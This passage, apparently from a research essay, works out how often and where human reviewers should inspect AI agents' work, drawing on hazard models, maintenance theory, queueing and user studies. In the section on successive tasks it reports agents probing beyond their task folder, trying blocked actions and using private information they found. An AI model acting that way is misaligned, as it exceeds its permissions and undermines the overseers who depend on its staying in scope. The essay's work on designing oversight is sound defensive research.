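An agent that misunderstands its assignment is wrong from the start, and the failed runs described earlier often went wrong within the first few steps or because of a faulty plan. A simple model assumes a probability q of starting wrong and a constant hazard rate λ afterwards, so the probability that nothing has gone wrong by time t is S(t) = (1 − q)e^(−λt).

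If q is 20% in the example run and λ is 0.072 per hour, the chance of eight clean hours is still 45%, but the chance of an error by the end of the first hour rises from 9.5% to 26%. Someone who records only whether runs succeeded can't tell the two versions apart, yet an early inspection is far more valuable in the version with misunderstandings.

Errors that the agent repairs don't appear in success rates. If it makes λ errors an hour and repairs a share r of them, only λ(1 − r) an hour do lasting damage. An agent that makes 0.25 errors an hour and repairs 60% of them leaves 0.1 an hour unrepaired, the same as one that makes 0.1 and repairs none. Inspecting the first agent often would turn up many problems that it was about to fix. Kwa and colleagues read 63 transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an older one, which tended to repeat actions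 that hadn't worked.

Human help can hide errors in the same way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, among OpenAI's successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one intervention. If a supervisor records a 60% success rate on such tasks, fewer than 30% of them may have succeeded without help. The hazard used to plan inspections should include every time the agent needed help, because someone had to be there to give it.

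Long runs can also make each step harder. Zhao tested this with arithmetic problems that a program could check at every step. The model started with a number and, at each step, multiplied it by one listed value and added another. Each of the 100 problems had a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps, and Zhao ran each version eight times. In the initial experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in 573 of 800 runs of the long version.

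In a repeat of the experiment, among runs that were correct through step 18, the model failed between steps 19 and 24 in 1.8% of the short runs and 13.4% of the long ones. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens (small chunks of text). A second model showed a larger overall difference, about half of it due to the lists. This undermines using METR's data as evidence about what happens during a run, because doing so assumes that the start of a long task is as easy as a short task.

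The same experiments gave direct evidence of a rising hazard. With a constant hazard, the chance of getting all 48 steps right is the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the initial experiment, the model got all 48 right about 50 percentage points less often than that. When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to the level of a short task. These were small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. If the effect carries over, a reviewer who confirms the work so far and restarts the agent from there would reduce later errors as well as finding earlier ones.

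### Successive tasks and different kinds of error

An agent may also change over a series of assignments. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, followed agents as epidemiologists follow groups of people. In their reliability study, 106 agents, built on nine models, each worked through 20 data-analysis tasks. The agents gave wrong or missing answers in 31% of the first ten tasks and 29% of the last ten, so the hazard per task was almost constant.

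Their habits were less stable. They inspected the data before choosing how to analyse it in 83% of the first ten tasks, but only 68% of the later ten. Agents that had checked more often on earlier tasks were less likely to get the next one wrong. Assuming that checking was the cause, the researchers estimate that the agents would have had about 7% fewer wrong or missing answers if they had all checked as often as the top quarter did. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 14%, so a drop in checking is at most a weak sign that errors are about to increase.

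A separate study in the same paper counted probing, which the researchers define as searching outside the task folder, trying something the system blocks, or using private information the agent has found. The 200 agents probed in 17% to 19% of tasks throughout a series of 18. Over the same series, they opened unnecessary files inside the folder less often, in 32% of the first six tasks but 19% of the later twelve. A supervisor who watched only for unnecessary files would have thought the agents were becoming more disciplined.

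Few agents probed at close to the average rate of 18% of tasks. Only 36% probed at all, and those did so in about half of their tasks. With an independent 18% chance of probing in each task, 97% of agents would have probed at least once. A supervisor would therefore learn more from an agent's own record than from the average.

These data sets count different events. METR's horizons and OpenAI's success rates count tasks that the agent failed to complete. A failed task may contain no serious error, for example if the agent ran out of time. Zhao's experiments count the first wrong step, whether or not the model could have corrected it later. The reliability study counts wrong or missing final answers. None would count a case where an agent read private files it had no reason to open and then finished its work correctly.

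A supervisor who worries about both bad work and forbidden actions needs a hazard rate for each. Suppose the example run's hazard of 0.1 per hour covers only errors in the migration, and the agent also has an 18% chance of probing during the eight hours. That adds a hazard of about 0.025 per hour. If the two are independent, the chance that a run has neither falls from 45% to 37%. A more capable agent might halve the hazard of errors without changing the hazard of probing.

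## The interval that balances reviewer time against delay

A supervisor who knows the hazard rate can calculate how likely an error is before the next inspection, but still has to decide how much of that risk to accept. Inspecting more often takes more of the reviewer's time but leaves less work to redo after an error, so the supervisor should choose the interval that minimizes the total expected time spent reviewing and redoing work.

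### The square-root rule

Let c be the cost of one inspection, λ the hazard rate, and d the loss for each hour that an error goes unnoticed. A reviewer who inspects every T hours spends c/T per hour on inspections. Errors begin at a rate of λ per hour. If an error is equally likely to begin at any point between two inspections, it goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average and costs dT/2. The total cost per hour is therefore

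c/T + λdT/2.

Making the interval longer by a small amount δ saves about cδ/T² in inspections and adds λdδ/2 in losses. The total is lowest when these two changes cancel, which happens at

T* = √(2c/(λd)).

In the example run, c is 5 reviewer-minutes, λ is 0.1 per hour and d is 60 reviewer-minutes per hour. T* is then √(10/6) hours, or 77 minutes.

| Interval | Inspections (reviewer-minutes per hour, rounded) | Expected loss | Total |
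|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10.0 | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| 1 hour | 5.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| 77 minutes | 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 2 hours | 2.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| 4 hours | 1.3 | 12.0 | 13.3 |

The total changes little near its minimum. It is at most 8.0 reviewer-minutes per hour for any interval between 60 and 100 minutes, so the supervisor can round to a convenient interval. With six inspections 80 minutes apart, the last at the end of the run, the total is about 62 reviewer-minutes over the whole run, compared with about 155 for a single inspection at the end. The supervisor accepts a 12% chance that an error begins in any given 77-minute interval.

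At the best interval, the time spent inspecting equals the time lost to errors found late. *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, by Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, points this out for a version of the formula that computer engineers use. A reviewer can use this equality to correct a schedule without estimating λ or d. If they spend 20 minutes a day inspecting and lose 120 minutes a day to errors found late, they are inspecting too seldom, and the better interval is the current one multiplied by √(20/120), or about 0.4.

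If an agent can go wrong in several ways, each way has its own λ and d, and the supervisor adds up the products λd. Suppose the migration agent also has a hazard of 0.025 per hour for probing, and each undiscovered hour of probing does damage equivalent to 240 reviewer-minutes. This adds 6 to the λd of 6 from ordinary errors, so probing affects the schedule as much as those errors do, even though it is rarer. The best interval falls to 55 minutes.

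### The same formula in maintenance and computing

Reliability engineers studied this problem in equipment that stands idle until someone needs it. A hospital's emergency generator can fail without anyone noticing until the next test or the next power cut. In the 1960s Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan worked out how to schedule tests so as to minimise the cost of testing plus the cost of undetected failure. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Nakagawa's textbook on maintenance theory, gives the exact condition for a constant hazard:

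e^(λT) − (1 + λT) = λc/d.

When λT is small, e^(λT) is close to 1 + λT + (λT)²/2, and substituting this gives the square-root rule. For the example run, the exact solution is 76 minutes. This version counts reviewer time and delay only until the reviewer finds the first error. If the reviewer corrects each error and the agent carries on, the chapter's other formula gives 81 minutes. According to the chapter, a business deciding how often to reorder stock uses the same square root, with the charge for each order in place of c and the cost of storage in place of d.

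The approximation is less accurate for long intervals because it counts every error in full, even though a second error does little extra harm to work that the first has already ruined. Correcting for this lowers the estimated burden of inspecting every four hours from 13.3 to 11.8 reviewer-minutes per hour.

The inspection interval should change if the hazard changes during a run. Keller (1974), in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, treated inspections as a continuous flow whose rate can vary. If the loss is proportional to the delay, the best rate at each moment is √(λd/(2c)), where λ is the hazard at that moment, so quadrupling the hazard halves the interval. If the migration agent's hazard were 0.4 per hour at the start, when it might have misunderstood the assignment, and 0.1 afterwards, the reviewer should inspect about every 39 minutes at first and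 every 77 minutes later.

Supervisors need not put much effort into finding the optimal schedule. In *Inspection policies*, Kaio and Osaki (1988) compared Barlow's optimal schedule with three simpler ones for a machine that becomes more likely to fail as it ages. The costs of the simpler schedules were all within half a percent of the optimum, and they recommend using whichever schedule is convenient.

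Computer engineers also arrived at a square root when working out how often a program should save its state. A long calculation can crash, so the program regularly saves a copy and restarts from the latest one. Programmers call these copies checkpoints, although no person has to approve them. In 1974, Young showed in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* that the best time between copies is roughly √(2 × time to save × average time between failures). For an IBM installation where jobs failed about every 14.7 hours and saving took 15 seconds, he got 21 minutes. The calculation for the example run is the same as for a program that takes five minutes to save and crashes every ten hours.

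*A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) shows that a slightly adjusted version of Young's formula lengthens the whole calculation by less than 5% compared with the true optimum, even when saving takes half as long as the average time between failures. It also shows that the time needed to restart after a crash doesn't affect the best interval. Reviewers can similarly ignore a fixed repair time when choosing how often to inspect. If every error takes an extra 20 minutes to fix, whenever they find it, inspecting more often doesn't save any of those 20 minutes.

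Unlike a crash, an agent's error usually isn't obvious immediately. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, studied a closer parallel, in which faulty hardware corrupts data and the program keeps running. They proved that the best interval between saves doesn't depend on how long such errors take to come to light, correcting an earlier paper's conclusion that the program should save less often when they take longer. The delay adds to the expected loss once per error, whatever the interval. Suppose the misread dates in the example run produce no visible symptom for the first 20 minutes. The expected loss rises by 2 reviewer-minutes per hour, but the reviewer should still inspect every 77 minutes.

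Silent errors cause a second difficulty because the reviewer may not be able to tell when an error began. The reviewer then has to discard everything since the last inspection that found the work sound, including the good work done before the error. This raises the loss per error from dT/2 to dT, and the best interval falls to √(c/(λd)), or 55 minutes.

Aupy and colleagues consider saving several copies between checks when checking takes longer than saving, as it does with a human reviewer. When a check fails, the program goes back through the copies to find the last correct one. If the migration agent saved the new database every ten minutes, the reviewer could test a few copies and would lose at most ten minutes of good work. They could then go back to inspecting roughly every 77 minutes, if testing the copies is quick.

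### Inspections that miss errors

So far the reviewer has noticed every error at the first inspection after it began. Suppose instead that they notice it with probability p each time, independently of earlier attempts. The first inspection comes T/2 after the error on average. The expected number of inspections needed is 1/p, so the error lasts a further (1/p − 1) intervals beyond the first inspection. The mean delay is

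T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2).

Replacing T/2 with this gives a best interval of √(c/(λd(1/p − 1/2))). Kaio and Osaki derive the same factor but write it in terms of the chance of missing a failure.

| Detection probability, p | Mean delay, in intervals | Best interval in the example run | Cost per hour (reviewer-minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 77 minutes | 7.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 70 minutes | 8.6 |
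| 0.7 | 0.93 | 57 minutes | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 45 minutes | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | 4.50 | 26 minutes | 23.2 |

A reviewer who misses half the errors should inspect every 45 minutes, but the combined loss from inspection time and delay is still much higher than for a perfect reviewer. Reading more carefully may help more than inspecting more often. If spending ten minutes on each inspection instead of five raised the share of errors caught (p) from 0.5 to 0.9, the best interval would be 99 minutes and the combined loss would fall from 13.4 to 12.1 reviewer-minutes per hour.

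A reviewer who can miss errors should also make the first interval longer than the others. The agent has had no time to go wrong at the start, but an error may remain after an inspection that found nothing. In an example with a 10% chance of missing a failure and no false alarms, Kaio and Osaki found that the best first interval was 15.1 time units and the later ones 13.4. This correction is small and does not apply to an agent that may have misunderstood its assignment from the start.

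False alarms lengthen the best interval because they add to the average time an inspection takes. If one inspection in ten leads the reviewer to spend 20 minutes investigating a problem that doesn't exist, the average inspection takes 2 more minutes of reviewer time, and the best interval rises from 77 to 92 minutes. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives exact schedules for tests that take time and can be wrong, for any pattern of failures.

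All the intervals in the table depend on each inspection having an independent chance of catching an error. But a reviewer who doesn't know that the old database puts the day before the month will read "03/04" as March 4 and approve it at every inspection.

A reviewer might always notice half of the agent's errors and never notice the other half. Each new error would still have a 50% chance of being found at the next inspection, so a study that showed each error to the reviewer once could not distinguish this reviewer from the one with p = 0.5. But frequent inspection helps only with the errors this reviewer can recognise, whose hazard is 0.05 per hour. The best interval is √(2 × 5/(0.05 × 60)) hours, or 110 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for p = 0.5. The other errors last until the end of the run and cause an expected loss equivalent to 84 reviewer-minutes, however often the reviewer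 looks.

The supervisor should therefore find out whether repeated inspections catch what earlier ones missed. Measured detection rates usually come from a single look at each error, so they don't show this. If the same errors keep getting through, the supervisor should use the time for a different kind of check, such as asking a colleague who knows the old database to review the work or running a program that compares dates between the two systems.

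### Sheridan's model

The square-root rule treats the agent as either working correctly or not. Often, though, a supervisor checks a process to adjust something, and the adjustment gradually goes out of date. *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) models a supervisor who resets a process at every reading, using the best information available, and wants the highest payoff net of the cost of the readings.

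His procedure uses preposterior analysis, which estimates the value of information before collecting it. The supervisor lists what a reading might show and works out the best action for each result. The reading's value is the average payoff from those actions, weighted by the probability of each result, minus the expected payoff from acting without a new reading. As the process drifts, an old reading becomes less informative and its remaining value falls.

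Suppose customers keep using the old database during the migration, and demand is heavy half the time and light the other half. The agent can't measure demand, so the reviewer has to tell it whether to copy records slowly or quickly. An hour at the right speed is worth 20 reviewer-minutes, and an hour at the wrong speed is worth nothing. A reviewer who guesses will be right half the time, so guessing is worth 10 reviewer-minutes per hour on average. Immediately after a reading of demand, the speed is certain to be correct, so it is worth 20 reviewer-minutes per hour.

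After a reading, demand changes at unpredictable moments. There is a 75% chance that it matches the reading after one hour, and a 62.5% chance after two. The advantage over guessing therefore halves every hour, from 10 reviewer-minutes per hour to 5 and then 2.5. Over T hours, one reading gains 14.4 × (1 − 0.5^T) reviewer-minutes, and taking it uses 5.

| Time between readings | Gain over guessing, after paying for readings (reviewer-minutes per hour) |
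|---|---|
| 30 minutes | −1.5 |
| 1 hour | 2.2 |
| 1 hour 46 minutes | 2.9 |
| 3 hours | 2.5 |
| 8 hours | 1.2 |

The best time between readings is 1 hour 46 minutes. At that point, the old reading's advantage over guessing has fallen to 2.9 reviewer-minutes per hour, which equals the schedule's average net gain. Until then, the reviewer does better to keep using the old reading, and after that to replace it. A reviewer who checked every half hour would do worse than one who guessed all day. If a reading took more than 14.4 reviewer-minutes, no schedule would be worthwhile, because a reading would never save as much time as it took, however long the reviewer used it.

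The square-root rule has no such cut-off in a long enough run, because an unnoticed error keeps costing money until someone finds it. The rule would also apply to Sheridan's model if demand could drift further and further from the last reading, so that the expected loss per hour grew in proportion to the reading's age. The average loss over an interval would then be proportional to its length, T.

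Moray (1980) objects in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* that calculating the best interval and tracking when it ends become a second task, which the operator has to finish before the interval is over. An alarm clock can track the time for someone reviewing an agent, but they still have to estimate how fast the situation is changing. Sheridan and Rouse tested people on a prediction task of this kind, and *Supervisory sampling and control* reports that participants tended to avoid long intervals even when these were optimal. In the migration example, a reviewer with that habit would take new readings while the old one was still useful.

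### One reviewer and several agents

An inspection that takes five minutes every 77 minutes leaves 72 minutes free. In principle, one reviewer could use that time to inspect other agents and supervise about 15 in total. Researchers who study robots have a similar calculation. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich defined neglect time as how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time as how long the person needs to bring it back up. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage, is then

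neglect time / interaction time + 1.

With a neglect time of 72 minutes and an interaction time of five minutes, the fan-out is again about 15. But an operator can often measure a robot's neglect time by watching it slow down or stop. An agent that has misread the dates keeps working at full speed, so its supervisor has to calculate the neglect time from the hazard and the costs.

The limit of 15 also holds only if no two agents need attention at the same time. If every inspection took exactly five minutes, the reviewer could inspect the agents in a fixed order and none would wait. In practice, some inspections take one minute and others fifteen. The table is based on inspection times that follow an exponential distribution with an average of five minutes, and on each agent becoming due again 72 minutes after its last inspection ended. These are standard assumptions in queueing theory, the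 mathematics of waiting lines.

| Agents | Average wait for the reviewer | Average time between inspections | Share of reviewer's time spent inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 minutes | 79 minutes | 32% |
| 9 | 4.2 minutes | 81 minutes | 55% |
| 12 | 7.4 minutes | 84 minutes | 71% |
| 15 | 12.4 minutes | 89 minutes | 84% |
| 20 | 26.7 minutes | 104 minutes | 96% |

Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied operators of several unmanned aircraft, added waiting time to the interaction time in the fan-out formula. With nine agents, the average wait is 4.2 minutes and the formula gives 72/(5 + 4.2) + 1, or 8.8, so this stricter version allows about nine agents at most.

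Whether the reviewer should accept that limit depends on whether the agents keep working while they wait. If they do, waiting only makes the interval slightly longer, and with 15 agents the loss per agent rises from 7.7 to just 7.8 reviewer-minutes per hour. If they have to stop until the reviewer has finished, each of the 15 agents is idle for about 17 of every 89 minutes. Cummings and Mitchell's formula suits the second case better.

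Repairs lower the limit further, because each hour of unnoticed error creates 60 reviewer-minutes of work that someone has to do. If the same reviewer does it, each agent takes up 7.7 minutes of their time per hour instead of 3.9, and they can supervise at most seven agents, even without any waiting. The square-root rule still gives the best interval, since minimizing the total reviewer time per agent also maximizes the number of agents. But repairs make waiting worse, because an error found after the average delay takes 39 minutes to fix, and all the other agents have to wait until the reviewer has finished.

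When several agents are waiting, the reviewer also has to choose which to inspect first. *A Queueing Model of Many-Instrument Visual Sampling* (Carbonell, 1966) treats a jet pilot's instruments as a queue for the pilot's attention and measures the urgency of each by the risk of not looking at it.

For agents, the urgency is roughly the chance that an error has begun since the last inspection, multiplied by the hourly loss. Suppose a reviewer inspected the migration agent 40 minutes ago and another agent 20 minutes ago. Both have a hazard of 0.1 per hour, but the second agent writes to customers, and each hour of unnoticed error there loses 240 reviewer-minutes. The expected loss from waiting is about 4 reviewer-minutes per hour for the migration agent and about 8 for the second agent. The reviewer should therefore inspect the second agent first, even though the migration agent has waited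 longer.

### Misjudging the inputs

The square root reduces the effect of bad estimates. If the supervisor's figure for λ or d is ten times too high, the interval is too short by a factor of √10, or 3.2, so in the example run they would inspect every 24 minutes. If the figure is ten times too low, they would inspect about every four hours. Either mistake raises the combined loss from reviewing and delay from 7.7 to 13.5 reviewer-minutes per hour, an increase of 74%. A twofold mistake raises it by only 6%.

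This reduces the effect of uncertainty about λ. With the example run's costs and an agent that works at human speed, the published hazards give intervals from 23 minutes to about four and a half hours. The longest is about 12 times the shortest, whereas with a fixed limit on the risk per interval it would be about 140 times the shortest.

The interval depends on λ and d only through their product, so errors in the two estimates can cancel or compound. If both estimates are ten times too low, the interval is ten times too long. For the example run it would be 13 hours, and the reviewer would not look until the run was over.

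Underestimating d by some factor wastes the same percentage as overestimating it by that factor, but it wastes more time. Suppose the supervisor assumes a d of 60 and inspects every 77 minutes. If the true loss is 600 reviewer-minutes per hour, inspections and delay together take about 43 reviewer-minutes per hour, compared with 24 at the best interval. If the true loss is only 6, they take 4.3, compared with 2.4. Underestimating therefore wastes about 18 reviewer-minutes per hour and overestimating less than 2, so a supervisor who is unsure should choose the shorter interval. Keller also derived a schedule for someone who does not know the probability of failure, which minimizes the largest possible expected total.

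The reviewer time each inspection takes, c, is the easiest input to measure, but supervisors can still undercount it. Someone who interrupts their own work to inspect an agent may need ten minutes afterwards to recover their concentration. Including those minutes raises c from 5 to 15 minutes and the best interval from 77 to 134 minutes.

Reading time can have the opposite effect. A reviewer who always reads the same share of the steps reads the same number of steps per hour whatever the interval, so only the fixed part of each visit belongs in c. If that reviewer spends two of the five minutes opening the log and remembering the plan, and the rest reading, c is 2 and the best interval is 49 minutes.

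The loss per hour, d, is the hardest number to measure. A supervisor can time inspections and count errors in old runs, but to measure d they have to know how much more damage an error would have done if nobody had found it for another hour. Reviewers correct errors when they find them, so the records include only the damage done up to that point.

Rare, severe errors make the average loss especially hard to estimate. Suppose that 99 out of 100 errors lose 30 reviewer-minutes per hour, but the other one makes the billing system send out 3,000 wrong invoices an hour, each of which takes nine minutes to correct. The average loss is then 300 reviewer-minutes per hour, and the best interval is 35 minutes. A supervisor who has studied 50 errors has a 60% chance of having seen none of the severe ones, in which case they would estimate d at 30 and inspect every 110 minutes.

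The hourly loss may also grow while an error goes unnoticed, because one wrong record can lead the agent to create several more. If the total loss from an error grows with the square of the delay and is still 60 reviewer-minutes after one hour, review time plus expected loss, per hour, becomes c/T + 20λT². The best interval is then the cube root of c/(40λ), or 65 minutes in the example run. Two errors that do the same damage in an hour can therefore need different schedules, and someone who always finds errors within an hour has no data to distinguish them. There is no useful value of d for harm that cannot be undone, such as the deletion of the old database.

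## Placing checks within a plan: dependent steps and irreversible actions

Inspecting at fixed intervals makes sense when every hour of a run is about equally risky, but in many plans the risk varies. The migration agent might spend the first hour matching old columns to new ones and the rest of the day copying records. A mistake in the matching ruins all the copying, so a supervisor would want to check the matches before the copying starts. A plan can also contain irreversible steps, and a check after one of them is too late to prevent a mistake.

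### How people check an agent's work

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) began by watching eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as planning a trip and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people followed the same cycle. They compared the agent's result with what they had wanted (confirmation). If it looked wrong, they read from the beginning until they found the first wrong step (diagnosis). They told the agent how to fix it (correction), then waited while it repeated the work from that step on (redo). All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 included diagnosis and 33 included correction.

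Seven of the eight participants disliked seeing the work only at the end, but one said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step. In five trials the participant failed to identify an error, though in two of those it was debatable whether the agent's choice of hotel was an error.

### Choosing the checks that take the least time

The researchers turned this cycle into a model that chooses where to put checkpoints. A plan has N steps, and the last checkpoint always comes after step N. Each step has its own probability of being right if all earlier steps are right. After one mistake, every later step counts as wrong until someone corrects the mistake. The researchers assume that the user notices any mistake at the next checkpoint and that work that passes a checkpoint needs no further checking.

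Let C be the time the user needs to confirm the work at a checkpoint, D the time to examine one step during diagnosis, K the time to explain a correction, and R the time the agent needs to redo one step while the user waits. Let V(i) be the lowest expected user time still needed once the first i steps are known to be right. If the next checkpoint comes after step j, the expected time is

T(i, j) = C + S(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(i, m) × [(m − i)D + K + (j − m + 1)R + V(m − 1)].

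S(i, j) is the chance that steps i + 1 to j all go right. F(i, m) is the chance that the first mistake after step i is at step m, and the sum covers every m from i + 1 to j. The user always spends C on the check. If the work is right, the plan continues from step j. If the first mistake was at step m, the user examines steps i + 1 to m, explains the correction and waits while the agent redoes steps m to j. The plan then continues from step m − 1, because the redone steps could be wrong too.

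V(i) is the smallest value of T(i, j) over all possible positions j of the next checkpoint. No work remains after the last step, so V(N) is zero, and the calculation runs backwards from there. From step N − 1 there is only one place for the next checkpoint, from step N − 2 there are two, and so on. For a 16-step plan, this method, called dynamic programming, evaluates 136 intervals between checkpoints instead of 32,768 complete schedules.

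The correction time K does not affect where the checkpoints should go, just as a fixed repair time does not affect the result under the square-root rule. The researchers leave K out of the calculation, and so do the examples below.

### A plan with two steps

Suppose C, D and R are all one minute, and each of two steps succeeds with probability s. The user can check after each step or only at the end.

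The calculation starts with the second step. If the user knows the first step is right, checking the second takes one minute. With probability 1 − s the second step is wrong, and the user spends one minute diagnosing the error and another redoing the step before checking it again. The expected time is therefore V(1) = 1 + (1 − s)(2 + V(1)), so V(1) is 1.33 minutes when s is 0.9 and 4 minutes when s is 0.5.

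Let E be the expected time when the user checks only at the end. A mistake in the first step costs one minute of diagnosis and two of redoing, and the plan starts again. A mistake in the second costs two minutes of diagnosis and one of redoing, and the plan continues from step 1. Therefore

E = 1 + (1 − s)(3 + E) + s(1 − s)(3 + V(1)).

If B is the expected time when the user checks after both steps, then

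B = 1 + s × V(1) + (1 − s)(2 + B).

| Success per step, s | Check only at the end | Check after both steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.08 minutes | 2.06 minutes |
| 0.9 | 1.88 minutes | 2.67 minutes |
| 0.5 | 8.50 minutes | 8.00 minutes |

These figures assume that the user keeps the same schedule after a mistake. If the user can switch to the better schedule at that point, the worse figure falls to 2.59 minutes when s is 0.9 and to 8.25 minutes when s is 0.5, but it is still the worse of the two.

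The first check adds a minute whenever the first step is right, because the user has to check again at the end. It saves a minute of redoing work if the first step is wrong, and a minute of diagnosis if only the second step is wrong. If each step is right with probability s, the check adds a minute with probability s and saves one with probability 1 − s². These are equal when s is about 0.62, so the first check is worthwhile only when s is lower than that.

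### Where the risky step comes

When a plan has more steps, the position of the risky one matters. Suppose the migration has four stages. Three of them each succeed 95% of the time and one succeeds 70%, so the whole plan succeeds at the first attempt 60% of the time. A check takes 5 minutes, examining a stage takes 5, and redoing one takes 30.

| Schedule | Risky stage first | Risky stage last |
|---|---|---|
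| Check only at the end | 73 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Check after every stage | 43 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Best schedule | 39 minutes | 38 minutes |

The best schedule has two checks, one of them at the end. If the risky stage comes first, the other check goes immediately after it, which saves nearly half the time compared with checking only at the end. If the risky stage comes last, the other check goes after the second stage, but this saves only about five minutes because few later steps depend on the risky stage, so little work is lost when it fails.

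In a simulation by Zhou and colleagues, the middle four steps of a 16-step task had a lower success rate than the rest, and the best schedule checked those steps more often. In another simulation, confirming the work took longer as the task went on, and the checks were further apart towards the end.

### The trial with 48 people

The researchers then compared the model's schedule with checking only at the end. Each of 48 participants supervised simulated agents on three tasks: filling an online shopping cart in 8 steps, editing an image in 12, and playing a cooking game in 16. Everyone used both schedules on each task. The content differed between schedules, but the error was in the same place.

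The average time fell from 265 seconds to 229 (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks. Nearly all the time saved was on tasks with early errors, where the average fell by about 29%. It fell by about 2% for errors in the middle and rose by 4.5% for late errors. A late error leaves little work to redo, so catching it slightly sooner saves less time than the earlier checks take.

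The average saving probably overstates what users would gain, because six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of such tasks would have no errors, and intermediate checks could only slow those down. If checks saved 36 seconds on each of the other tasks, the average saving would be about 24 seconds, minus the time spent on unnecessary checks. Seeing mostly agents that needed correcting may also have influenced participants' preferences.

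Waiting for the agent to work made up 78% of the measured time. Someone who does other work while the agent runs would lose less time when it has to redo a step, though each check would then interrupt them. But the model may underestimate the benefit of frequent checks because it used a fixed confirmation time for each task. In the trial, the average confirmation took 38% less time with intermediate checks, because people had fewer steps to consider at once.

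The trial with people compared the calculated schedule only with a single check at the end, so it can't show whether the calculated positions were better than a simple rule such as checking every four steps. The researchers did simulate one simple rule, placing checks at random. At its best frequency, this rule took only slightly longer than the calculated schedule on all three tasks. The steps within each task were equally reliable, so most of the benefit came from having the right number of checks. Positions should matter more when some steps are less reliable than others, as in the migration with the risky first stage, but the trial didn't include such a plan.

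### Whether one error spoils the rest

The model also assumes that an agent never recovers from a mistake without help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs and found that agents resolved 54.8% of the errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% of those on web tasks on their own. A typical recovery took two or three steps, but the longest took 78.

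If a supervisor counts only the 45% of desktop errors that last, the square-root rule makes the interval between checks about one and a half times as long. But resolving only some errors may not save a task. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they resolved every error, compared with 18% when they resolved only some and 21% when they resolved none. The assumption that one error spoils the rest therefore seems more reasonable for errors that last.

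Recovery also depends on the feedback an agent gets from its environment. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs, mostly of software and computer-use tasks. After a first mistake, agents solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the computer-use tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to failing tests and error messages, which show software agents that something is wrong. A supervisor can therefore leave more time between checks when the work has good automatic tests.

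Mistakes also made further mistakes more likely. In the software runs, the next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one. In the computer-use runs, the figures were 5% and 58%. These numbers may understate the lasting damage, because a step counted as correct if it was reasonable in itself, even when it built on an earlier error. About 43% of failed runs had no single decisive mistake, so a model based on finding the first wrong step would not describe them well.

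### What more reliable agents need

The trial assumed that agents got between 87.5% and 93% of steps right, based on runs of agents from 2025. Zhou and colleagues also varied the success rate for a 16-step image-editing task. The best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the rate was 70% or lower, and only the final check when it was 99%.

The times assumed in that simulation explain the result. Confirming takes 10 seconds, diagnosis 3 seconds per step and redoing 10 seconds per step. At 99% success per step, a check halfway through adds about 9 seconds on average and saves about 8. In a task twice as long, with the same success rate per step, the check still adds about 9 seconds but saves about 30. More reliable agents need fewer checks on the same task, but people also give them longer tasks.

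The example run has a success rate of 99.83% per step, but it has 480 steps. If each check takes five minutes, redoing a step takes one minute and diagnosis takes little time, the best schedule still has about six checks, roughly the number the square-root rule gives.

Under the square-root rule, an agent that makes a quarter as many errors can work twice as long between checks. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the version of the rule for an agent that, when a check fails, discards all its work since the last successful check.

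One test used GPT-6 Astra on 16-step chains of arithmetic, where about 4.9% of steps were wrong. When a check took as much work as 1, 4 or 16 steps, the rule predicted that checking every 4, 8 or 16 steps, respectively, would require the least total work. The measurements agreed in all three cases. A program did the checking and made no mistakes, so the test supports the rule's arithmetic but doesn't show how well people would check.

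### When an irreversible step needs approval

All these calculations assume that someone can redo a wrong step. For an irreversible step, the supervisor can only require approval beforehand or let the agent go ahead.

Let e be the chance that the step is wrong, L the loss if the agent carries it out anyway, and a the cost of asking someone. The detection probability p is now the chance that this person refuses a wrong step. Without approval, the expected loss is eL. With approval, the loss occurs only if the person misses the error, so the expected total is a + e(1 − p)L. Approval is worthwhile when

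e × L × p > a.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general form of this rule: a system should defer to an expert when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus any loss from asking.

The chance of error depends on the agent as well as the step. In a worked example, *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) assumes a human who answers correctly 80% of the time. The robot should ask for help if it diagnoses its failures correctly less than 59% of the time, and otherwise act on its own diagnosis. If the penalty for asking doubles, the threshold falls to 24%.

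The cost a should also include the harm from refusing good steps. In the first experiment below, people refused 8% to 14% of harmless requests, so requiring approval can delay work that was going well.

### How often people refuse a harmful request

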